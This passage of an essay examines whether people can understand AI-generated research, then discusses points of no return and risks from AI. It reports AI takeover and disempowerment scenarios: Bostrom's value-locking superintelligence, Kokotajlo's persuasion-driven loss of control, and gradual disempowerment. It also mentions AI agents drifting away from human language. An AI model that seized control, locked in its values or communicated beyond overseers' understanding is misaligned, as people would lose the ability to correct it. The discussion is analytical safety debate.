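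AlphaZero's neural network turns each position on the board into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so a position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. To find a direction, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with a worse sequence it had also considered. If *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) are the network's numbers after move *t* in the better and worse sequences, they wanted a vector *v* such that

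*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every move *t*

Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favors concepts that involve only a few of the numbers.

Many of these vectors stood for ideas that players already knew, or fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples and apply to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's. This removed 27.1% of the rest and left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

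Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept at each of three stages. They first tried to find the best moves unaided. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves but no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. All four improved. The largest gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

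In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defenses. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade of nine points for six, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

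Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight would have been rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and admit that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions could have tested this, but the study didn't include one. It did make that comparison for the weaker program, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions.

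The puzzles also tested whether players chose AlphaZero's moves, not whether they could explain them. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop's detour, but warned that they might not have captured it fully. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. So a person can apparently learn part of a skill from a machine even when nobody can say exactly what the skill is. That helps in a chess game, but other researchers can't examine or criticize an idea that no one has stated.

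A program's best ideas may be especially hard to state. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of its network. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the program's strength. But Schut and colleagues took their concepts from two of AlphaZero's late layers, and the grandmasters still made progress. Human players may therefore be able to learn ideas that don't match human concepts.

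Chess suits this kind of teaching unusually well, because a program can mark every answer and the pupils were among the best players in the world. The central estimate in the Riemann proof would be much harder to teach through a dozen examples.

### AI as a tutor

Several experiments have tested AI as a teacher of more ordinary material. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a purpose-built learning system gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those who used a plain AI assistant (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with the purpose-built system did better than about 71% of those with the plain assistant. The purpose-built system's advantage over an AI model told to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance.

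*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants access to an AI assistant. Those with access later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to write text for them lost their gains once they had to work alone.

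These improvements are real but modest compared with what would be needed in the backlog model, where even doubling people's capacity once gains them only two years. Higher test scores after a lesson also don't show that people could learn twice as much in a year. Apart from the chess study, there is very little evidence on whether an AI system can teach people something it discovered itself.

### Learning a programming library with AI

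People often use AI to finish a task, and learn less from the task as a result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced Python programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer every second while other functions run. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had 35 minutes, was told to finish as quickly as possible, and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

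According to Anthropic, which hosted the research, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more.

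Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
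| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Programmers who asked the AI assistant for explanations learned about as much as those who worked without AI, or perhaps more. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so telling everyone to ask might not raise scores as much.

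The instructions stressed speed, so the experiment shows what people learn while working and is a poor test of what they could learn by studying. Learning while working still matters a great deal for research, because scientists acquire much of their skill by doing research. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports similar harm in trials with a total of 1,222 participants. AI help improved their work at first, but they did worse when they later worked alone, by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed.

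The damage can be hard to see from outside. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two people can submit the same AI-assisted work even if only one has learned anything. He followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. His data are consistent with the idea that supervised contests, which ban AI, let in people who use it alongside practice and keep out those who use it instead of practising.

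### Difficulty that helps people learn

Tao worries that over-polished proofs hide their hard steps, which would also make them harder to learn from. He complains that current AI tools often explain trivial steps at length and new ones only briefly. Human authors can help readers by describing their false starts, but AI systems give little information about how they found a proof.

Tao's examples come from his own experience rather than an experiment, but they fit the results with Trio, where programmers working without the assistant learned from errors it would have prevented. They also fit the chess study, in which the grandmasters struggled with each puzzle before seeing the answer.

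Tao distinguishes useful difficulty from "artificial" friction, such as typos and disorganization, which teaches nobody anything. Suppose a mathematician needs 100 hours to understand a proof, 60 of them for looking up papers, deciphering notation and filling in routine steps, and 40 for thinking through the new idea. If AI eliminated the 60 hours, she would learn 2.5 times as fast. In the backlog model, where findings double every two years, that would delay the decline in the share of findings people understand by less than three years.

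People could go on keeping up only if the 40 hours shrank too, and the best way to shrink them is to find a simpler idea. Mathematicians do this when they replace a theorem's first proof with a better one, usually while working the theorem into textbooks. Tao thinks AI tools will help least with this stage, the last of his five, because it depends on many people agreeing about what matters. An AI system might still propose a hundred simpler proofs for them to choose from. If AI systems found simplifications as fast as they found new results, the work per result could keep falling, but there isn't yet enough evidence to say whether they will.

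The form in which AI delivers its results also affects how much work people must do to understand them. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI for physics has been moving away from results that people can read. Early programs searched data for short formulas, while Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts the weather with a neural network that contains no explicit laws of motion. The paper compares such systems to ancient astronomy. People knew that 235 lunar months almost exactly equal 19 years, and could predict the phases of the Moon without knowing about gravity. Shalyt and colleagues blame the trend on incentives and practical choices, and think developers could reverse it.

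Human capacity to understand research could also shrink. Emmanuel Jeannot, a French computer scientist, argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions may train fewer students. Output would rise at first, but years later fewer experts would be able to understand it. The backlog would grow even if machines produced no more findings than before. For this reason, Heidari and Mohseni recommend that new researchers choose methods, run analyses and fix errors without AI until they are competent. Supervisors could enforce this, and examiners could check students' competence by asking them to carry out an analysis live.

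### Illusions of understanding

People may also believe they are keeping up when they aren't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, and then to write out how each one works. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that scientists who rely on AI are prone to this "illusion of explanatory depth" and to two others. They may think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. They may also think that an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

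Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist, trace the problem to people's habit of relying on experts they trust. People do this because nobody can know everything, and it usually works well, but they can easily mistake the experts' knowledge for their own. Research that Messeri and Crockett cite suggests that people trust AI more when a task seems objective, when they have too much to do, and when the task gets harder. Scientists facing a large backlog are in this position, so a growing backlog might make them more likely to overestimate how much they understand.

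Messeri and Crockett argue from earlier research and don't measure how many scientists have these illusions. They also say that better AI models can't cure them, which seems too strong. A system that asked its users to explain a result and pointed out the gaps would do what Rozenblit and Keil did. But researchers may not want such a system, because reading a clear summary is more pleasant than being tested on it.

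If Messeri and Crockett are right, surveys that ask scientists whether they understand their field will make the backlog look smaller than it is. Asking them to explain particular results without help would give better evidence.

### Untested hypotheses and unread papers

Nobody seems to have measured how many results across the sciences are still waiting to be understood, but there are signs of backlogs in checking and testing ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that experiments remain slow and expensive, so many of these ideas may go untested.

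An untested hypothesis, like Weitzman's untried combinations, doesn't add to the backlog of understanding until someone has verified it. It may well be wrong, so it isn't a finding, and the scientist who holds it may understand it perfectly.

The number of unread papers is also growing. Messeri and Crockett quote researchers who describe the volume of publications as "threatening to exceed the cognitive limits of human processing capacities". Tao says the literature was growing and referees were under strain before modern AI, and he expects AI to make both problems much worse. Heidari and Mohseni note that there are many AI-assisted papers and few human reviewers, and they think journals will have to limit how many papers each author may submit.

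But a count of papers can overstate the number of findings, because some papers are wrong and a researcher can divide one result among three thin papers. Even if nobody else has read a paper, at least its author normally understands it. That is no longer true if an AI system did the work and the author can't explain it. To turn a count of papers into a measure of understanding, someone would have to check which results in a sample of the papers are correct and question their authors.

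### Four rules for unexplained findings

If people can't understand everything, they can at least keep track of what they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules:

- **Labeling**: a paper that reports an AI-generated result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence**: an argument that relies on an unexplained finding says so.
- **Building understanding**: explaining a finding counts as research, so funders pay for it and universities give credit for it.
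- **Priority**: researchers first explain findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect decisions about what science should pursue.

Under the rule on dependence, a number theorist who used Alpöge's proof in late November 2026 would have noted that nobody could yet explain it. Without such notes, the next author might cite the number theorist's paper as ordinary human work. After a few more citations, no one would know how much of the field depended on a proof that only machines had followed.

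Explaining the most important findings first could make researchers' limited capacity go much further. Suppose a field has 1,000 unexplained findings and its researchers can explain 50 a year. If they worked in random order, they would take ten years to explain half of the 50 most important findings. If they could identify those 50 in advance, they could explain them all in the first year. However, people may not know which findings are important until they understand them, though they can count how many other results depend on each one.

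The labels rely on authors to judge what they understand, and an author who wrongly believes they understand a result will mislabel it in good faith. Heidari and Mohseni want reviewers and examiners to test such claims by asking questions. Tao suggests a similar rule, that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. But journals are already short of reviewers, and AI companies don't have to publish in journals. Heidari and Mohseni concede that their recommendations don't bind the companies and won't be enough by themselves.

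### The cost of insisting on understanding

The most serious objection to all this is that it takes time and money. If AI could cure a disease years sooner by working without people, insisting on human-led research would lead to more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules would let doctors use an AI-discovered treatment as soon as trials had shown that it worked, and researchers could explain it later. They add that people who don't understand a treatment are worse at foreseeing and correcting its failures, and that humanity has to remain able to repair or replace the systems it depends on.

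They also make an exception for emergencies. AI could carry out the research without waiting for anyone to understand it if the stakes were exceptional, the people affected or their representatives had agreed democratically, and the researchers disclosed what they had done. The results would then get priority for later explanation. This seems sensible, but a democratic decision can take months, which might be too long in a pandemic.

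Heidari and Mohseni admit that these replies don't remove the whole cost, because money spent on explaining a drug that works can't be spent on finding another. The size of the cost depends on whether explanations lead to further discoveries. Mokyr's history of technology suggests that they usually do, so explaining the first drug may be the quickest way to find the second. This argument would be much weaker if machines could build on findings that nobody understood.

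Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems might discover new kinds of mathematics that they could communicate to one another but not to people, so that "attempts at human understanding might just slow down progress". In some experiments, AI agents cooperating on a task have already drifted away from ordinary language. Shalyt and colleagues reject the conclusion that seeking human understanding would only slow progress. They argue that physics still needs explicit theories that experiments can refute, and that a system that only predicts can be retrained when it fails but gives no one a principle to question. They also expect people to need explanations to supervise AI and direct it towards discoveries it can't yet make.

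The point about explicit theories doesn't quite answer the objection. A theory could be explicit and refutable but written in mathematics that only machines could follow, and other machines could test it. The point about direction is better, but it holds only while people can improve on what the machines would do alone. By METR's account, they still could at Anthropic in October 2026. As long as they can, researchers who understand their results probably speed up progress. If they no longer can, explaining results to people may well slow research down, and the case for explaining them will rest on the value of understanding and on people's ability to correct mistakes and decide for themselves what to do.

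## What would count as a point of no return

To pilots, the "point of no return" is the place on a flight beyond which a plane no longer has enough fuel to get back to where it took off. Suppose a plane has fuel for ten hours and flies out at 500 kilometers an hour, but a headwind would slow it to 400 on the way home. If it flies out for *t* hours, it needs 1.25*t* hours to return. The round trip takes ten hours when *t* is about 4.4, so the plane can no longer get back after flying out about 2,200 kilometers.

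Nobody on board notices anything at that moment. More than half the fuel is left, and the plane will probably land safely somewhere else. It has only lost the ability to reach one airport, and refueling in the air would restore that.

Claims that humanity might pass a point of no return are often much vaguer. To test one, we need answers to four questions:

- What would people lose that they had before?
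- Who could restore it?
- By what means?
- How soon could they do it, and would that be soon enough?

A ceiling on human understanding would not count as a point of no return, because people can't lose a theory they were never able to grasp. The limit would be permanent, but nobody could ever have turned back from it.

### Forecasts and backlogs

As a writer, Vinge worried about losing the ability to forecast. In the 1998 debate about his ideas, the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko proposed replacing the singularity with a "concept horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer and moves as the observer does. Chislenko thought most people had already reached theirs, because they had never had a workable model of how technology and society develop together. The future would confuse them about equally whether it came quickly or slowly. Large research organizations, meanwhile, might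 predict the whole system better than anyone had before.

People can push a forecasting horizon back. Better data and models have extended the range of weather forecasts by about a day per decade since Chislenko listed their accuracy among the things that had stopped improving. A forecast for six days ahead is now roughly as good as one for three or four days ahead was then. Technology would probably also become easier to forecast, without any new effort, if it changed more slowly. So losing the ability to forecast isn't itself a point of no return, although people might reach one by doing something irreversible while they can't see ahead.

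A backlog of unexplained results is also reversible, though sometimes very slowly. In the simple model earlier, the community whose capacity never grew would need 96 years to clear its backlog once new findings stopped. It could catch up because it still had the findings and people able to study them. Heidari and Mohseni treat the gap between verified and understood findings as one sign of how much a field depends on AI, and think each field can decide how large a gap to accept.

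Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that scientists have always been losing some understanding. Most physicists use instruments based on results they couldn't derive themselves, and hardly anyone still does statistical software's calculations by hand. They answer that in such cases the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and teachers, who could answer questions about it. But an AI system can take over a task without anyone keeping the understanding, and it can take over the checking too.

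The size of a backlog is therefore a poor guide to whether it is permanent. A million unexplained theorems in a public archive would be no great danger if thousands of mathematicians could read them, but even one unexplained process might be more serious if only one company's AI model can carry it out.

### Roman concrete and other lost techniques

People have lost techniques before and often recovered them. The dome of the Pantheon in Rome, finished in about AD 126, is 43 meters across, and nobody has since built a larger one from unreinforced concrete. Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a mortar that set even under water. After the Western Empire fell, builders in most of Europe largely stopped making it.

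In the first century BC the architect Vitruvius recommended two parts of ash to one of lime for building in the sea. Copies of his book survived, so the instructions were never lost. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar for a lighthouse on rocks off Plymouth. He tested many kinds of lime and found that limestone containing clay produced one that set under water. This discovery helped lead to modern cement.

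Researchers did not understand why Roman concrete lasts so long. In 2023 a team led by Admir Masic at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered a partial explanation. The concrete contains small white lumps of lime, which many researchers had blamed on careless mixing. When water enters a crack, it dissolves some of this lime, which then forms new crystals and seals the crack. In the team's tests, cracks half a millimeter wide closed within two weeks.

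So engineers recovered a working equivalent after more than a thousand years, and part of the explanation after nearly nineteen hundred. They had no living Roman builders to ask, but they had a book, standing buildings, the same raw materials and time to experiment. In other cases people have replaced a technique without recovering it. Nobody knows exactly what went into Greek fire, the weapon that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies, but modern chemists can easily make something more destructive.

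Losing knowledge of nature is much less final than losing knowledge of the past. Scientists can rediscover a lost technique, such as how the Romans made concrete, because lime and volcanic ash react today as they did then. Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, of which seven survive complete, and no experiment can recover the others.

A lost technique is harder to recover if no one understood why it worked, as the United States found with a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. Workers stopped making it in 1989. About a decade later, the government wanted more, but few of those workers were left, and they had kept poor records. A new plant followed the old process, but its product didn't work properly. It took years to find out that the material depended on an impurity in the original ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original workers hadn't known that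 the impurity mattered.

These examples are a biased sample. Historians can only count a technique as lost if it left some trace, and people need that trace to recover it. Europeans could also manage without Roman concrete for a thousand years, much longer than most modern societies could go without their essential systems.

### When nobody is left to teach

A field might reach the point where no living person understands it and nobody is preparing to learn. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could begin, called "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, and companies have less reason to train them. Fewer people can then do the work, so handing it to AI becomes more attractive, even if AI isn't yet very good at it.

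A field's recovery time could depend heavily on how many experts are left to teach. Suppose a field used to have 1,000 experts, each expert can train two more every five years, and the new experts teach at the same rate. Ignoring retirements, the number of experts triples every five years. A field with 500 experts left would be back to 1,000 in about three years, and one with ten would need about 21. If none were left, people would have to start again from whatever the experts had written down.

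A skill can also decline while many people are still practicing it. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled a group in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled member. Most learners do worse than their model, but now and then one does better, and this is likelier in a large group. In each generation,

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short and β measures how much copies vary. The average holds steady when *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, that takes about 620 learners. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, it takes about 4,550. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have made fewer kinds of tools after the rising sea cut them off from Australia, though other researchers dispute both the evidence and the explanation.

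The equation also allows for recovery, since the average starts to rise if enough people take up the skill again. AI systems might also teach a field that had no human experts left, though there is still little evidence on how well people learn from machines. As long as children are born who could learn, a break in teaching looks more like a delay of some generations than a permanent loss.

Knowledge that people stopped teaching could be lost permanently if something else also went wrong. This could happen if the records disappeared too and people couldn't rediscover the knowledge by experiment. It could also happen if people died out, or if those in power prevented them from learning and they couldn't remove those in power.

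### Systems that nobody could rebuild in time

Heidari and Mohseni begin their paper by imagining an oracle that answers every question correctly but never says why. A society that relied on it would have excellent vaccines, but nobody could carry on if the oracle disappeared. Capability retention, the third part of their definition of understanding, is meant to prevent this.

Losing a technology is most dangerous when people's reserves would run out before they could recover it. Close to half the world's population depends on food grown with synthetic fertilizer, and the world's stocks of grain would last only a few months. If all the fertilizer factories stopped and people took ten years to restart them, a very large number of people would starve, even though the technique would have been lost for a far shorter time than Roman concrete was.

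People can understand a system and still be unable to restart it. Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a complete blackout, engineers begin with the few that can start by themselves, usually with a diesel generator or falling water. This is called a black start. A country with no such stations could have thousands of engineers who knew how the grid worked and no way to turn it back on. A similar circular dependency could form if AI systems maintained the software of power grids and chip factories, and people couldn't repair that software without working AI.

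Grid operators test their black-start stations, and other organizations could run similar tests. A hospital could work for a day without its AI systems, or a software company could ask its staff to rebuild an important program by themselves. If they failed, they would at least discover the problem while help was still available. People only need to be able to build a replacement that does the essential work, not an exact copy of the system. For example, an old, inefficient fertilizer plant would be enough to prevent a famine.

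A terrible failure would be a point of no return for civilization only if the survivors could never rebuild. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a catastrophe that destroys civilization and also ruins the environment. Some people think modern industry would be hard to restart even if the environment survived, because earlier generations have burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. But survivors would have libraries, plenty of scrap metal, and the knowledge that farming and industry are possible. Their ancestors developed both with none of these. People seem likely to recover eventually, but nobody can be confident of that because such a recovery has never happened.

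### Losing the power to change course

People can usually recover from the losses described so far because they can still decide to pay for teachers, keep spare power stations or slow down research. If they lost the power to make such decisions, they might not be able to recover from any other loss.

Ord's account of existential catastrophe covers this case. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes three ways humanity could get stuck in a bad future: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, or a civilization that survives in a terrible form it can't escape. The catastrophe may happen well before its effects appear. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his example of climate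 change, where people's actions this century might all but guarantee a later disaster.

Extinction easily meets the test for a point of no return, because nobody would be left to restore anything. A permanent dystopia is harder to believe in. Past tyrants died, and their successors quarreled. Tyrants also needed soldiers to obey them and farmers to feed them, and both could refuse. A permanent dystopia would have to be free of these weaknesses.

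Nick Bostrom suggested in the 1998 debate how this might happen. He called his idea the track hypothesis, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would have the values its builders gave it, unless they made a serious mistake.
2. It would not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology would let it rearrange the world to suit those values.
4. The future therefore contains a number of "tracks", each leading to the world that best satisfies a particular set of values, and once events are on one of them they will stay on it to the end.

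Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence whose goal was to make as many park benches as possible. The point of no return would be when its values came to dominate, perhaps years before anyone saw many benches. This assumes that one set of values would prevail and that nobody could correct it later. If several superintelligences with different goals kept competing, perhaps none would achieve its goal. The values that prevailed could even be good, but people would still have lost the ability to choose differently.

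### A point of no return before any visible change

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the day that matters is when people lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk from AI, which might be years before machines take control. He thinks people who worry about AI pay too much attention to the later date. In one of his examples, developers have a superhuman AI confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other groups will soon build and release their own versions, and there isn't time to dissuade them. In another, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, but it has made politics so hostile that governments will no longer listen to warnings. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence over several years rather than in a day.

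Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that economic growth might give no warning of a point of no return. AI can replace workers across the economy only if it is cheaper than they are, but a single AI that cost a million dollars a day might still be very useful to a political faction. Building factories and finding customers for new products also takes time, whereas power can shift quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire in about two years. Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not take off until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to stop Europe from becoming dominant, though he warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

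The example shows why it is important to say what people have lost. By 1980 nearly all of Europe's colonies had become independent, so the loss of self-government was reversible, even if reversing it took centuries. But many of the peoples and languages of the Americas had disappeared, and nothing could restore them. Kokotajlo also writes that changing course would have been "a lot harder" in 1700 than in 1500, which is a weaker claim than saying it was impossible.

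The same difficulty arises with political will. *AI timelines and points of no return* describes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still turn off the most powerful AI systems but have too little political will to do it. One commenter objected that will can disappear and come back, so its absence isn't a point of no return. The author replied that the phrase was meant for governments so captive that they had no independent will left. That would be a real loss of power, but from outside it might look much like ordinary reluctance.

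### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation of how people might lose power for good without any machine seizing it. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century.
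2. Once AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't.
3. Institutions that don't need people have less reason to look after them. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies depends on its citizens less than one that taxes their wages.
4. Using one institution to control another can make things worse. If the state pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, it gains power over the people who depend on it.
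5. In the end, people can no longer influence what happens to them, even if each AI system is doing what its owner asked.

People might have no means of reversing the change. In the past, workers who wanted to change a government could go on strike, and soldiers could refuse to fire on them. Both threats work only if somebody needs workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruelest regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

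They also think people might not notice the loss. The economy could grow quickly, and people might live well on investments or state payments while machines made more and more of the decisions. If AI systems wrote the laws as well, people might need an AI system to tell them what the laws meant. Citizens would then lose some power along with their understanding, since they can't easily object to a rule they don't understand.

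The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. People could end up in a similar position, formally in charge of machines that don't need their approval. But English kings knew they were losing power, and some fought to keep it. The monarchy's decline also shows that a gradual change can include several crises and partly reverse. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649 and abolished the monarchy. It returned in 1660 with fewer powers, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after trying to rule more independently.

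In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a slow danger is easier to deal with than a sudden one, because people will understand it much better once it begins and can use AI systems to help if those systems are not seriously misaligned. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI that shares human aims could increase people's control over events, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent.

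This is persuasive as long as people learn about the problem faster than they lose the ability to respond. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will, because the companies that profit from replacing them can spend part of the profit on influencing politics and culture. But they don't say how much influence people could lose before recovery became impossible, and they list that among the questions for future research.

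In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that their scenario contains feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. He thinks people would organize against such a change, and that conflict could make it branch or reverse. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a rumor that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it.

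The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks between institutions and suggest ways for people to keep their influence. But they assume that resistance will mostly fail. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a lot of resistance, but he doesn't show that it would succeed. People would have a good chance if they resisted while they still had economic and military importance, so the timing matters a great deal.

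### Collingridge's dilemma

Controlling a technology early is difficult because people don't yet know what harm it will do, even though that is when they can change it most easily. This problem is called Collingridge's dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust thrown up by cars on unsealed roads. The commissioners could hardly have foreseen traffic jams or suburbs that nobody could live in without a car.

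He advised accepting that mistakes will happen and choosing technologies that make them easy to discover and cheap to correct. A city can change its bus routes next year, for example, but it can't easily move a subway tunnel. People could apply this to AI by keeping a second way of doing important work and avoiding dependence on a single supplier.

Most technologies become expensive to change, but people can still change them. American drivers began using leaded gasoline in 1923, although doctors warned about it at the time, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. Governments could still end its use after 98 years, but they couldn't undo the damage to the brains of children who had breathed the lead. If a technology takes away people's power to change course, they could be unable to correct the mistake of waiting for clear evidence.

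Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that might give an earlier warning, such as the share of major business decisions made by AI systems and the complexity of new laws. These would show a trend, but nobody knows what level would be dangerous. A complicated tax law, for example, isn't proof that people have lost control of their government, since people have written many such laws without AI.

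### Observed and expected acceleration

AI companies face a version of Collingridge's dilemma when they decide how fast progress must be before they act. They can act when they expect an acceleration or wait until they observe one.

Waiting produces better evidence, but it arrives later. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year, and a company measures it by averaging over the past twelve months. The true pace reaches twice its original level after a year. The average reaches that level nearly six months later, when the true pace is 2.8 times the original. If outside experts then take eleven weeks to confirm the result, as METR did at Anthropic, the true pace will be 3.2 times the original when they finish.

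Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The threshold applies whether the company has observed this doubling or only expects it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, 2026, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it didn't think the model had met the threshold but that this was uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

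Anthropic's decision to count expectations seems right if the aim is to act in time. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that progress had already about doubled, which suggests that the company wasn't wildly premature. But outsiders can check an expectation much less easily than a measurement, especially when most of the evidence is secret. A company could also expect too little when crossing a threshold would be inconvenient, or too much when it would impress investors.

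How much evidence people should demand depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If a precaution causes a loss of *C*, the disaster it would prevent causes a loss of *L*, and the disaster has probability *p* without it, the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100 times *C*, a probability above 1% is enough. This favors acting early against irreversible losses. But anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss, so the probability still has to be based on evidence.

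Crossing a threshold must also lead to action. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain level unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 the company dropped this pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. An executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company may therefore correctly recognize a dangerous moment and still not stop.

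### Proposals to hold the pace

If no company will slow down alone, someone has to make them all do it. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's October filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did.

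In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government was far too slow for AI. In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

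A wait of 60 to 90 days would be short compared with the time people need to understand a difficult result. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, which is longer than the shorter wait and only just within the longer one. But a fixed wait would become more important as AI research got faster. If each generation of models has to wait that long before helping to build the next, there can be at most four to six generations a year, no matter how quickly the machines work. The weak point is the phrase "much stronger", because a company could avoid the wait by releasing many slightly stronger models.

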